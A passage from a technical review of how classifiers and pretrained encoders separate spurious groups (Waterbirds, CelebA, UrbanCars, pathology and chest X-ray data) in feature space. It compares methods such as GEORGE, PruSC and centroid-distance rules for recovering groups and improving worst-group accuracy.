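A small example shows how this separates training from test features. Suppose the core and spurious coordinates are ±1 and the head gives them weights of 1 and 2. A minority example then scores 1 − 2 = −1 toward its own class, so the head misclassifies it. The head can also add a multiple of each minority training example's noise to its weights, enough to raise that example's score by 2. Every minority training example then scores about +1 and is classified correctly. In 2,048 dimensions, two random noise vectors are almost at right angles, so memorizing one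 example changes a new example's score by only about 0.04. Memorizing all 240 minority examples of Waterbirds changes a new example's score by about 0.7, up or down at random. New minority examples still score around −1, and the head gets only about 7% of them right.

Measurements on training features can miss this failure. For two classes, NC1 depends only on the variance along the line between the class centroids. If memorization moves minority training examples to the same position as the majority along that line, NC1 on the training set can be close to zero while new minority examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

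## Recovering groups by clustering trained classifiers

If the groups of a class occupy different regions of feature space, an algorithm should be able to find them from the features and class labels, without group labels. Several methods for raising worst-group accuracy rely on this, so their results also test whether the groups are separated. Both the accuracy of the recovered groups and the improvement in worst-group accuracy after training on them matter. More accurate groups don't always bring a larger improvement. One method recovered a group almost perfectly but didn't improve worst-group accuracy, while others improved it a lot using groups that were mostly wrong.

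### GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues proposed a method called GEORGE. It trains a classifier with ERM, clusters the features of each class separately, and then trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters in place of the groups. The full clustering procedure has three steps:

1. Reduce the features to one or two dimensions with UMAP. This algorithm links each example to its nearest neighbours (ten in these experiments) and arranges the points so that linked points lie close together. Like t-SNE, it preserves neighbours better than distances.
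2. Fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters to each class, and keep the number of clusters with the best average silhouette score.
3. Over-cluster by splitting every cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a cluster of its own if its points have a higher silhouette score than before the split and it isn't too small.

GEORGE also keeps the version of the second network that does best on its worst cluster of validation images, so it needs no group labels at any stage. *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024) describes GEORGE as an exception among such methods, but says it assumes the groups are easy to separate in feature space.

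On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE reduced each picture to a single number, the component of its features perpendicular to the decision boundary, without using UMAP or over-clustering. With two classes, this number is a rescaled version of the head's score, so clustering can recover only groups that the head scores differently. In the background-dominated layout, clustering would separate the two groups of landbirds under a head with weights (1, 3), but not under one with weights (1, 0).

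Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking out the examples the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. On Waterbirds it worked better than UMAP, with a higher silhouette score and higher final accuracy. The Waterbirds result is therefore evidence that minority birds get different scores, as the argument from unequal accuracy predicts, but not that they form a visible cluster in 2,048 dimensions.

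### How well the clusters matched the groups

Precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group's images that the cluster contains. A random cluster has a precision equal to the group's share of its class. GEORGE found a cluster at least as good as the figures below in every training run, except for the digit 8, where it did so in 80% of runs. The last column follows approximately from the other figures and the group sizes.

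| Group | Features clustered | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of the rest of the class in the same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | Score | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | Score | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 10% |
| Blond men | Score | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 33% |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.3% |
| Digit 8 | UMAP | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.8% |

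The digit 8 comes from U-MNIST, where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the others. The training set has only 5% of the usual number of 8s. BiT is a ResNet-50 that other researchers pretrained on a very large image collection. Sohoni and colleagues clustered its features as an alternative to those of their own classifier.

The low precision for blond men, 0.14, mostly reflects how rare they are. Blond women outnumber them by more than 16 to 1, so a cluster with 88% of the men and a third of the women still consists mainly of women. The difference between those two shares is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the groups. It is 0.55 for the classifier's score and 0.68 for BiT, a much smaller gap than the one between their precisions, 0.14 and 0.93.

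Precision matters more for the second stage of training, because group DRO can raise the weight of a whole cluster but not of just the blond men inside it. Even if it put all the blond class's weight on the cluster found from the classifier's score, blond men would make up only about 14% of the weighted training data for that class. With the BiT cluster, they could make up 93%.

### What GEORGE gained from the clusters

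The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column shows group DRO with the true groups, as listed in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, clusters from BiT | 40.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

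The rise from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA doesn't show that the clusters were useful. Sohoni and colleagues also ran group DRO with the two classes as groups, and with random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. They report that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these controls. Only 15% of the training portraits are blond, so giving the blond class more weight probably helps blond men even without clustering.

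On Waterbirds, part of the remaining gap between GEORGE and training with the true groups came from the choice of when to stop training. Sohoni and colleagues normally weighted the validation images to match the training proportions, so minority groups counted for very little in that choice. Without this weighting, they selected better GEORGE checkpoints and its score rose to 83.3%, while ERM's fell slightly to 60.7%.

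Even imprecise clusters can reveal that a classifier is much less accurate on some kinds of images. The ERM network's accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average but 76.8% on its worst cluster. On CelebA, the figures were 95.7% and 56.7%. Both worst-cluster figures overstate the true worst-group accuracy because each cluster mixes minority images with easier ones.

The skin-lesion data (ISIC) gave the opposite result, with excellent recovery and no gain. Using UMAP, and without labels for coloured patches or biopsies, GEORGE put benign images with and without patches into different clusters over 99% of the time. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster of difficult cases, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

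Sohoni and colleagues measured performance on ISIC by the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one. For ERM this was 0.957 overall, 0.922 against benign images without patches, and 0.875 against biopsied ones. With GEORGE, the last two figures were 0.912 and 0.876. Group DRO with the true patch labels didn't help either, and barely reduced the training loss on images without patches. They suspect that these images are inherently harder, in which case better group labels can't fix the problem.

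### Choosing between feature spaces

GEORGE's silhouette rule would have rejected the BiT features that worked well on CelebA. On every dataset, clusters of BiT features had much lower silhouette scores than clusters of the classifier's features, so the score did not distinguish CelebA from the other datasets.

The number of dimensions may explain much of this. Sohoni and colleagues clustered the raw BiT features in 2,048 dimensions but reduced the classifier's features to one or two. If two groups have centroids 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, then along the line between the centroids, two members of the same group are on average 1.1 units apart, and the average silhouette is about 0.89. In 2,048 dimensions, the average distance is about 64.0 within a group and 64.8 between groups, so the silhouette falls to 0.01. Comparing silhouettes across different numbers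 of dimensions can therefore favour the worse features.

On the other datasets, BiT's clusters matched the groups less well than the trained classifier's did, and the 8s in U-MNIST never formed a cluster of their own. A classifier trained on the task is more likely than a general encoder to arrange its features by whatever affects its predictions.

### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

Le and colleagues give the clearest claim that an attribute dominates the features of a trained classifier. Their ERM network separated blond from non-blond portraits well in a t-SNE plot. Yet when they ran k-means on the features of all training images, the clusters were purer by gender than by hair colour:

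| Number of clusters | Purity by hair colour | Purity by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% |
| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% |

Le and colleagues list a different training set from the standard CelebA one, with 74,560 images and only 1,558 non-blond women instead of 71,629. Its floors are 74% for hair colour and 73% for gender, compared with about 85% and 58% for the standard set. More importantly, 96.4% of its images show either a non-blond man or a blond woman, so clusters that matched hair colour perfectly and ignored gender would already be 96.4% pure by gender. A gender purity of 96% is therefore much less remarkable here than it would be on the standard set.

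The difference between the two purities is more informative than either one. Suppose that non-blond men or blond women dominate every cluster. A misplaced image from one of these majority groups lowers both purities equally. A minority image lowers only one of them: purity by hair colour if it lies with its own gender, or purity by gender if it lies with its own hair colour. If purity counts every image equally, it follows that

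share of minority images that lie with their own gender = ½ + (gender purity − hair purity)/(2 × minority share).

Given a minority share of 3.57%, the result is 63% for four clusters, 54% for eight and 61% for sixteen. As attribute dominance predicts, more minority portraits are grouped with the other hair colour than with their own, but the margin is modest. The altered training set also makes CelebA resemble Waterbirds, so the result may not carry over to networks trained on the standard set.

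### Pruning a network to break up its clusters

Le and colleagues use the clusters to prune the network instead of passing them to group DRO. Their method, PruSC, removes about half of the weights, chosen so that the remaining network no longer groups images by cluster.

PruSC first runs k-means with eight clusters on the features of the training images. It treats images whose class differs from the dominant class of their cluster as hard cases. By the reasoning above, about 65% of the hard cases would be minority images, and they would include about 54% of all minority images. PruSC then builds a training set about 10% the size of the original, with equal numbers of images from each class. It includes all the hard cases and draws the rest evenly from the clusters.

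Next, the method gives every weight an adjustable score that determines whether to keep it, and trains these scores while the weights themselves stay fixed. The loss has a term for classification errors, a term that penalizes keeping weights, and a contrastive term. For an image with features *z*, the contrastive term is

−Σ log [exp(*z·z*⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(*z·z*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*z·z*⁻/τ))].

The *z*⁺ are features of images from the same class but other clusters, the *z*⁻ are features of images from the same cluster, whatever their class, and τ is a constant. With one *z*⁺ and one *z*⁻, the term is 0.69 if *z* is equally similar to both, and 0.13 if its inner product with *z*⁺ exceeds its inner product with *z*⁻ by 2τ. The loss thus pulls together features of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart features within each cluster. Finally, PruSC briefly trains the pruned network on the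 same small set, without the contrastive term.

A useful control trains only a new head on the same selected images and leaves the features alone. In the main comparison, which used ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | ERM | New head only | PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 67.7% | 89.7% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 75.5% | 82.5% |

Selecting better-balanced images explains some of the gain on CelebA and ISIC, but most of it came from changing the network. On Waterbirds, training a new head on the images PruSC selected hardly helped, probably because those images were still too unbalanced. A new head trained on a fully group-balanced set reached 91.5%, so the poor result with PruSC's images is weak evidence that the original features were inadequate.

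Le and colleagues also tested the steps separately on CelebA with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Its worst-group accuracy under ERM was about 50%. A new head alone raised this to 79.5%, and retraining the whole network on the selected images gave 78.9%. Pruning without the contrastive term gave only 41.8%, even with the same retraining. Contrastive pruning gave 43.7% without retraining and 89.6% with it. The contrastive term therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with retraining on the selected images.

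The ISIC result is hard to compare with GEORGE's lack of progress on that dataset because the two papers tested different groups. Sohoni and colleagues tested whether the classifier could tell malignant from benign lesions when neither had patches. The worst group for Le and colleagues was malignant lesions with pasted-on patches, which no clustering method can recover because the training data has none. PruSC could still improve accuracy on this group by making the features depend less on patches.

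### Distance to the class centroids

*Let Samples Speak* uses the difference in squared distances described earlier, *d*, which is the squared distance from an example to its own class centroid minus the squared distance to the nearest other centroid. It treats an example as minority if *d* is positive, meaning the example is closer to another class's centroid than to its own. With two classes, these are the examples that a nearest-centroid classifier would get wrong.

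In *Let Samples Speak*, Theorem 1 states when this works. The model has two equally common classes, with labels *y* = ±1. The core feature equals *y*, and the spurious feature equals *Ba*, where the attribute *a* = ±1 agrees with *y* in a share *ρ* of examples. All other coordinates are noise. The class centroids are then at ±((2*ρ* − 1)*B*, 1), and the noise cancels out of the difference in distances, leaving

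*d* = −4[1 + (2*ρ* − 1)*B*²] for the majority, and *d* = −4[1 − (2*ρ* − 1)*B*²] for the minority.

The majority is always closer to its own centroid. The minority is closer to the other one exactly when *B*² > 1/(2*ρ* − 1).

This is the same threshold at which the early network in SPARE's theory puts the minority on the wrong side of the boundary, with *B*² in place of *r*. The thresholds match because the two rules are the same linear classifier, although *Let Samples Speak* applies it to the features of a finished network. In SPARE's theory, the first steps of training move the weights along the average of label times input, which for balanced classes is also the direction from one class centroid to the other.

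The centroid rule finds a minority group only if that group lies close to the other class. In the background-dominated layout of the four-cluster sketch, with balanced classes and 95% correlation, a landbird on water has *d* ≈ +28 and the rule finds it. In the bird-dominated layout it has *d* ≈ −32, the same sign as the majority, so the rule finds no minority. Clustering the landbirds by themselves could still separate the two groups, because they don't overlap.

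The method then averages the centroids of the two recovered groups in each class with equal weight, so the result no longer depends on how common each group is. It learns to rescale each feature coordinate so that examples move toward these averages, and trains a new head on an equal number of examples from each recovered group. The correction takes seconds once the features are available. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI it rose only from 68.1% to 73.1%.

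Replacing the recovered groups with random ones on Waterbirds cut worst-group accuracy to 74.0%, which suggests that the groups mattered, but this ablation is hard to interpret. The method learned its rescaling from validation images, and in the Waterbirds validation set each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so random groups from that set should also give unbiased centroids. The improvement on CelebA is better evidence that the method recovered something useful, because the CelebA validation set is about as unbalanced as the training set.

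### Routing by error

Neural classification trees, the method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, split each class by the network's errors. After one to three epochs of training, each class's correctly classified training images go into an "easy" leaf and its misclassified ones into a "hard" leaf. New heads then learn to predict each image's leaf, which gives four possible answers in a two-class task. The process can repeat once more. At test time, the highest-scoring leaf gives both the class and a guess at whether the image belongs to a minority.

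The earlier formula for the minority's share of errors supports this design. If the background matches the label in 95% of images, and early predictions follow the background in 98% of each group, minority images make up about 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data.

The trained trees were less exact. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird leaf received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy one received 92.3% of landbirds on land. The hard waterbird leaf received 74.4% of waterbirds on land, and the easy one received 89.5% of waterbirds on water. On CelebA, the hard blond leaf received 73.3% of blond men, and the easy one received 74.2% of blond women. Because the majority groups are much larger, even a small share of their images can outnumber the minority images in a hard leaf. If all the remaining majority images went to the hard leaf of their class, minority images would make up 36%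 of that leaf for landbirds, 27% for waterbirds and 15% for blond portraits, at the training group sizes.

These precisions are close to GEORGE's 33%, 19% and 14%, but the trees reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, against 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. The quality of the recovered groups alone therefore can't explain the difference. The trees give each leaf its own head and rebalance the leaves during training, and on CelebA they draw the same number of images from every leaf.

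The trees lost this advantage on the digit datasets. On U-MNIST, they reached 93.7%, slightly below ERM's 93.9% and two points below GEORGE. The first network already classifies many of the rare 8s correctly, so its errors don't identify that group well. On five-class Coloured MNIST, the trees reached 72.9% and GEORGE 76.4%.

### Clusters and errors as signals

A classifier's errors can identify a minority group about as well as clusters do. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) tested this on the worst group in the Waterbirds training set, the 56 waterbirds on land, using features from a CLIP ResNet-50. The errors of Just Train Twice included 44 of the 56, a recall of 78.6%, with a precision of 24.1%. The errors of a preliminary classifier designed to rely more on the spurious attribute included 45, a recall of 80.4%, with a precision of 44.3%. GEORGE's clusters, from a different network, had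 a recall of 91% and a precision of 19% for the same group, which is not clearly better or worse.

Le and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running PruSC on CelebA with different definitions of its clusters:

| Clusters used by PruSC | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Errors of an early version of the network | 64.9% |
| True gender labels | 84.8% |
| k-means clusters of the features | 89.6% |

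The k-means clusters did far better here than the clusters defined by the errors. They also beat the true gender labels, so the advantage can't come only from recovering men and women more accurately. The errors and the gender labels each define two clusters, whereas k-means gave eight. Having more clusters may help the contrastive loss break up several attributes at once, including beards and age.

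A clearer advantage of clusters is that they can still be useful when the network makes few training errors. The ERM networks in Le and colleagues' main comparison classified about 99% of their training images correctly, which left few errors to learn from. Error-based methods then have to use an earlier version of the network, which someone has to choose. GEORGE's score-based clusters have a similar weakness, since a network that has memorized its minority images may give them much the same scores as the majority. Sohoni and colleagues avoided this on Waterbirds and CelebA by clustering the scores of strongly regularized classifiers. They found that the regularization moved the groups' scores further apart.

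*LACER* (Rastogi and Kirichenko, 2025) also avoids memorization by clustering held-out validation images, with high-loss images given more influence on the clusters. It then retrains only the head on the recovered groups. The method uses no group labels for training or for choosing settings, and its reported results are comparable to those from retraining the head with the true groups.

Weighting by loss could also correct the k-means failure described earlier. In that case, merging the two groups of waterbirds raised the k-means objective by 213, while splitting the largest group lowered it by slightly more, 227. If each waterbird on land counted twice because of its higher loss, merging would raise the objective by about 405, and k-means would keep the small group separate. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, though, so the weighting could draw clusters toward them instead.

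### When recovery fails

Weak attributes are hard to recover with any of these methods. *Let Samples Speak* acknowledges this limitation, which follows from its theorem. Methods that cluster early in training also depend on when the network learns the spurious feature. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), a benchmark study that trained over 5,000 models, found that methods for inferring groups work poorly when the network learns this feature late. An attribute that barely affects the features probably does little harm, but one that the network learns late can still lower worst-group accuracy after the method has fixed its groups.

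Class imbalance causes a different problem for methods based on errors. Waterbirds on land are so rare that misrouting 5.3% of the waterbirds on water into the hard leaf would make half of its images majority images, even if the leaf caught every minority image. If the class had only four times as many waterbirds on water as on land, the same misrouting rate would add about 12 majority images.

Clusters may also follow an attribute other than the one under study. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s by handwriting style, often isolating those with a bar through the stem. Accuracy on this small cluster was below 90%, lower than on the 8s, so the split exposed a real weakness in the classifier. The biopsied lesions in ISIC are a similar case. Clusters that don't match the benchmark's groups are therefore not always wrong, but they can direct training toward a group the benchmark doesn't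 measure.

Breaking up clusters without knowing what they represent can also harm some groups. Le and colleagues tested PruSC on six CelebA attributes, using ResNet-18. PruSC raised worst-group accuracy from 42.3% to 89.6% when the test portraits were grouped by hair colour and beard, but lowered it from 88.2% to 82.0% when they were grouped by hair colour and age. In the latter grouping, accuracy fell most for older people without blond hair.

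## Attribute clusters in pretrained encoders

The networks in the last two sections mostly learned their features from biased data, so the correlation between label and attribute could have caused the clusters. Pretrained encoders, which are feature extractors already trained on other data, allow a cleaner test. Researchers often use them frozen, meaning without further training. BiT, whose features helped to find the blond men in CelebA, is one such encoder. If a frozen encoder's features for UrbanCars pictures cluster by background, the UrbanCars labels can't be the cause, because the encoder wasn't trained on them. The clusters may still come from similar correlations in the encoder's own training data, or from the visual differences between backgrounds.

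### Cars and backgrounds in CLIP features

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, encoded UrbanCars images with a frozen CLIP model. They scaled each feature vector to length one and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which then equals their inner product.

| Pair of pictures | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 |
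| Same class, different backgrounds | 0.589 |
| Different classes, same background | 0.584 |

Changing the background lowers the similarity by 0.041, and changing the class lowers it by 0.046. For unit vectors, each drop is half the squared distance between the two centroids if the centroids have about the same length. The squared distance between backgrounds is therefore about 0.9 times the squared distance between classes. In the four-cluster sketch, this ratio was 0.11 for the bird-dominated layout and 9 for the background-dominated one, so CLIP is close to the point where neither factor dominates.

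The class may matter less than these figures suggest. The comparison holds the background fixed but apparently not the second spurious attribute, the object beside the car. In training, two cars of different classes appear beside different types of object about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for two cars of the same class, so the object probably accounts for part of the 0.046.

On these averages, a car is still slightly closer to its own class's majority when only its background breaks the pattern, but it is probably closer to the other class when its object breaks the pattern too. If the effects of class, background and object are additive, the bigger shift happens whenever changing the object lowers similarity by more than 0.003.

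Mertia and colleagues then looked at the most similar pairs of pictures from different classes. They kept 986 of the 16 million possible pairs:

| Shared by the pair | All cross-class pairs | The 986 most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither background nor object | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |
| At least one | 18.1% | 94.8% |

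If two cars from different classes share a background, one must follow the training correlation and the other must break it. The most similar cross-class pairs therefore help identify minority examples without attribute labels.

Selecting such an extreme tail exaggerates small differences. If the similarities were normally distributed with the spread implied by the paper's other figures, the average effect of the background would raise the share of pairs with a common background from 9.5% to about 40%. The actual share is 83%, so the closest pairs have more in common than the average effect explains. UrbanCars images are composites, so some of these pairs may contain the same background photograph.

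### A linear map learned from the closest pairs

Mertia and colleagues use these pairs to learn a matrix *W* that transforms the frozen features:

1. Collect the cross-class pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. Collect a similar number of same-class pairs whose similarity falls below another threshold.
3. Start with *W* as the identity matrix, so that it changes nothing. Then train it to push the cross-class pairs apart and pull the same-class pairs together.
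4. Freeze *W* and fit a linear head to the transformed features.

With *s* for the similarity of a pair after the transformation, the loss is

mean of max(0, *s* − *m*₁) over cross-class pairs + mean of max(0, *m*₂ − *s*) over same-class pairs.

The margins *m*₁ and *m*₂ stop the training from moving a pair once it is far enough apart or close enough together.

The main measure on UrbanCars is accuracy on the worse of the two groups in which both background and object conflict with the car. An ordinary linear head on the CLIP features gets 38.71%, and the new method gets 81.18%, with 90.59% accuracy overall. PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the spurious attributes and then removes them from the features, gets 3.23%. Giving PRISM the true attributes raises this to 17.74%, still well below the linear head. The text descriptions of background and object have overlapping directions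 in feature space (cosine 0.58), and the researchers suspect that removing one leaves part of the other behind.

The new method's worst-group accuracy, 81.18%, also appears in the main results table as the ordinary head's *overall* accuracy. The second use looks like the mistake. The supplement lists the same three worst-group figures for the ordinary head but gives its overall accuracy as 83.87%, which matches the 45.16-point gap reported in the text between that head's overall and worst-group accuracy (83.87 − 38.71). The new method's 81.18% fits the rest of the paper because it is 42.47 points above the ordinary head's 38.71%, as the text states. The single-run worst-group accuracies are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests 62 test pictures per group, and 81.18% is 151/186, a possible average over three runs.

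A linear head with weights *w* on the transformed features *Wx* computes *w·Wx*, which equals (*W*ᵀ*w*)·*x*, so a linear head on the original features *x* could have produced the same score. (The method also rescales each transformed vector to length one, which changes this only slightly.) CLIP's original features must therefore already have allowed a much better head than ordinary training found. The linear map helps by changing which head training finds, much as last-layer retraining does with balanced data.

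The loss worked best with both parts. A single run with both reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.87%, compared with 48.39% for pushing alone and 6.45% for pulling alone. Without the margins, each part did better alone (58.06% for pushing and 61.29% for pulling), but the two together did slightly worse (79.03%).

The map also moved the minority training pictures from an average of 47% of the way toward the opposing class to 11%, measured along the class direction. In the four-cluster sketch with 95% correlation, the same measurement between majority centroids would give 9% for the bird-dominated layout, 89% for the background-dominated one, and 47% if the two gaps were equal. These results agree well with the similarity figures.

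Other encoders gained less. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90% to 87.10% with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. With DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, it rose only from 80.65% to 83.87%, a gain of two pictures out of 62. On Waterbirds, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 73.67% to 80.01% with a CLIP encoder.

The method needs some minority examples, because without them no two examples from different classes would share an attribute value. Mertia and colleagues stress that the method's accuracy on BFFHQ, a set of portraits classified by age, grows with the minority share. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 84.00% to 95.87% as the minority share increased from 0.5% to 5%. But the ordinary head improved more, from 78.00% to 92.00%, so the method's advantage shrank.

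### Hospitals and scanners in pathology encoders

Pathology encoders offer clearer examples of attribute dominance. They turn microscope images of tissue into features, and the spurious attribute is the medical centre, which affects staining and scanning. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten of these encoders in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, they took the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre.

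Their data avoid the main problem with purity on Waterbirds. They selected equal numbers of patches from each available combination of cancer type and centre, and two randomly chosen patches are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre (21% in each case). A ratio below 1 therefore means that centre influences the neighbourhoods more than cancer type does. Nine encoders scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

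The errors resemble the UrbanCars pairs. When a nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and colon cancer, the neighbours that caused the error came disproportionately from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such neighbours came from the same centre, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Even so, a linear probe on Phikon-v2 features identified the cancer type with 83% accuracy and the centre with 99.3%. Predicting cancer type from the centre alone would give 25% accuracy in these data, no better than always guessing one common type. So the features contain a good deal of information about the cancer, even though the centre dominates their neighbourhoods.

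Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found the same dominance when they used k-means to cluster Phikon-v2 features of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. They compared the clusters with the centre labels and the cancer labels using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of images that two groupings both put together, and is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. It was 0.46 for the centre and 0.00 for whether the tissue contained cancer.

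The index of 0.46 probably understates the separation, because three of the centres used the same scanner and their images formed a single cloud. If each centre contributed the same number of images, clusters that matched the scanners perfectly would score only 0.48 against the centre labels. Filiot and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such encoders, then fine-tuned the network on images from other centres. After fine-tuning, the index was 0.01 for the centre and 0.67 for cancer.

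Pathology encoders of this kind learn without labels, so a correlation between label and hospital can't have created these clusters. In encoders that learn from labels or captions, such correlations make attributes like these easier to recover from the features. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested this with JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people rarely notice. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and trained ResNet-50s on versions of the data that varied in how many images had their class's setting. When the settings were random, a probe could barely identify them from the features. As the correlation between class and setting grew, the probe improved, and so did probes for other traces, such as the make of the camera.

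A repeat of the test used 6.4 million captioned photographs per training set and varied how strongly the caption's subject correlated with the camera settings. Networks trained on the more correlated sets more often confused photographs based on the camera. The results for probe accuracy were less consistent. Unlike compression, backgrounds often appear in captions, so representing them helps an encoder match pictures with captions even without a misleading correlation.

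### Chest X-ray attributes that no plot shows

An encoder can also represent an attribute without clustering examples by it. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six encoders that other groups had trained on X-rays and medical text. PCA plots of the features showed no pattern by sex, race or age. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to predict these attributes from the features. The table gives the range of AUC across the six encoders. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

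| Attribute | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.59–0.98 | 0.56–0.89 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Race | 0.45–0.82 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Age | 0.65–0.87 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.77–0.84 |

The AUC of 0.98 for sex came from MedImageInsight, one of the encoders whose plots showed no separation between groups. If the probe's scores are normally distributed for each sex, that AUC puts men and women 2.9 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. That direction evidently contributes little to the two directions in which the features vary most. The differences between group centroids were also small and spread over many dimensions.

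The contrast between clustering and encoding is even clearer for race. CXR-CLIP's nearest neighbours predicted race barely better than chance (0.55), while a linear probe on the same features reached 0.82. People of the same race don't have noticeably similar features overall, but a classifier can still find a direction that distinguishes between races.

Sourget and colleagues warn that encoding an attribute is not evidence of using it, and their results support this. Sex was the easiest attribute to recover with the small neural network, but the encoders' diagnostic accuracy differed more between age groups than between men and women. The clearest sign of a shortcut was that five of the six encoders detected collapsed lungs better in patients who already had a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. The researchers did not probe the features for drains, so the experiment doesn't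 link this shortcut to any arrangement in feature space.

### Separation and the value of balanced data

If an encoder separates two groups, a classifier head trained mostly on one may not work on the other. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) call this the latent separation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the further apart an encoder places two groups of the same class, the more a classifier's accuracy on each group depends on that group's share of the training data.

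Their Theorem 5.2 states one direction of this. Let ε be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' features within a class, averaged over the classes. Train two heads on datasets that differ only in the groups' shares. If *A*′ and *A*″ are the heads' overall accuracies, and *A*′(*g*) and *A*″(*g*) their accuracies on group *g*, then

|*A*′(*g*) − *A*″(*g*)| ≤ 4ε + |*A*′ − *A*″|.

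The theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed and that the mix of labels stays the same, both overall and within each group. When the groups' shares change, the overall mix can stay the same only if both groups have the same mix of labels. The proof also assumes that each head is optimal and that the classes are perfectly learnable. In the usual sense of those terms, such heads would make no errors, and the theorem would be trivial.

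The result doesn't need that last assumption. A head's accuracy on each group of a class differs from its accuracy on the whole class by at most the total variation distance between the groups, by the inequality between accuracy and total variation. Since both groups have the same mix of labels, averaging over the classes puts *A*′(*g*) within ε of *A*′, and *A*″(*g*) within ε of *A*″. The accuracy on a group can then change by at most 2ε + |*A*′ − *A*″|, where the 2ε term is half the theorem's allowance for separation.

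Alloula and colleagues tested the hypothesis on coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. For each attribute, they built eleven training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three networks per dataset on separate examples of the same task, then refitted each network's head on three random versions of every training set. Unlike the other encoders in this section, these networks had therefore already learned the task. The next table gives the change in a group's balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) as its share goes from 0% to 100%, estimated with a straight-line fit.

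| Attribute | Only the head retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| X-rays: frontal or lateral view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| X-rays: gender | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions: source of the photograph | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Comments: before or after 2017 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

On all three real datasets, more separated attributes had a significantly steeper effect on the loss. A group's share of the original training data, its initial accuracy and its class imbalance did not consistently predict the effect. But when only the head changed, the effects on accuracy were small even for well-separated groups.

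The experiments support the hypothesis better than they support the numerical bound. Alloula and colleagues estimated total variation separately along each principal component and averaged the results. If two groups were completely separate along one of 20 components and identical along the rest, their true distance would be 1 but the estimate would be 0.05. Small samples inflate the estimate instead. On the skin lesions, even random groups appeared so far apart that the bound exceeded 100 percentage points of accuracy, which made it uninformative.

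Only 10 of the 25 attributes met the theorem's condition that both groups have the same mix of labels. Fluid around the lungs, the disease in question, appears in 35% of X-rays from portable scanners and 11% of those from fixed scanners. Changing the share of training X-rays from each scanner type therefore also changes how common the disease is in training, which could affect accuracy even if the two groups were not separated in feature space.

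A more direct test forced the network to place frontal and lateral X-rays closer together. The slope of accuracy against group share fell from 0.016 to −0.007, as the hypothesis predicts, but overall accuracy dropped by more than ten points. Lungs look different in the two views, so separating the views probably helped with diagnosis.

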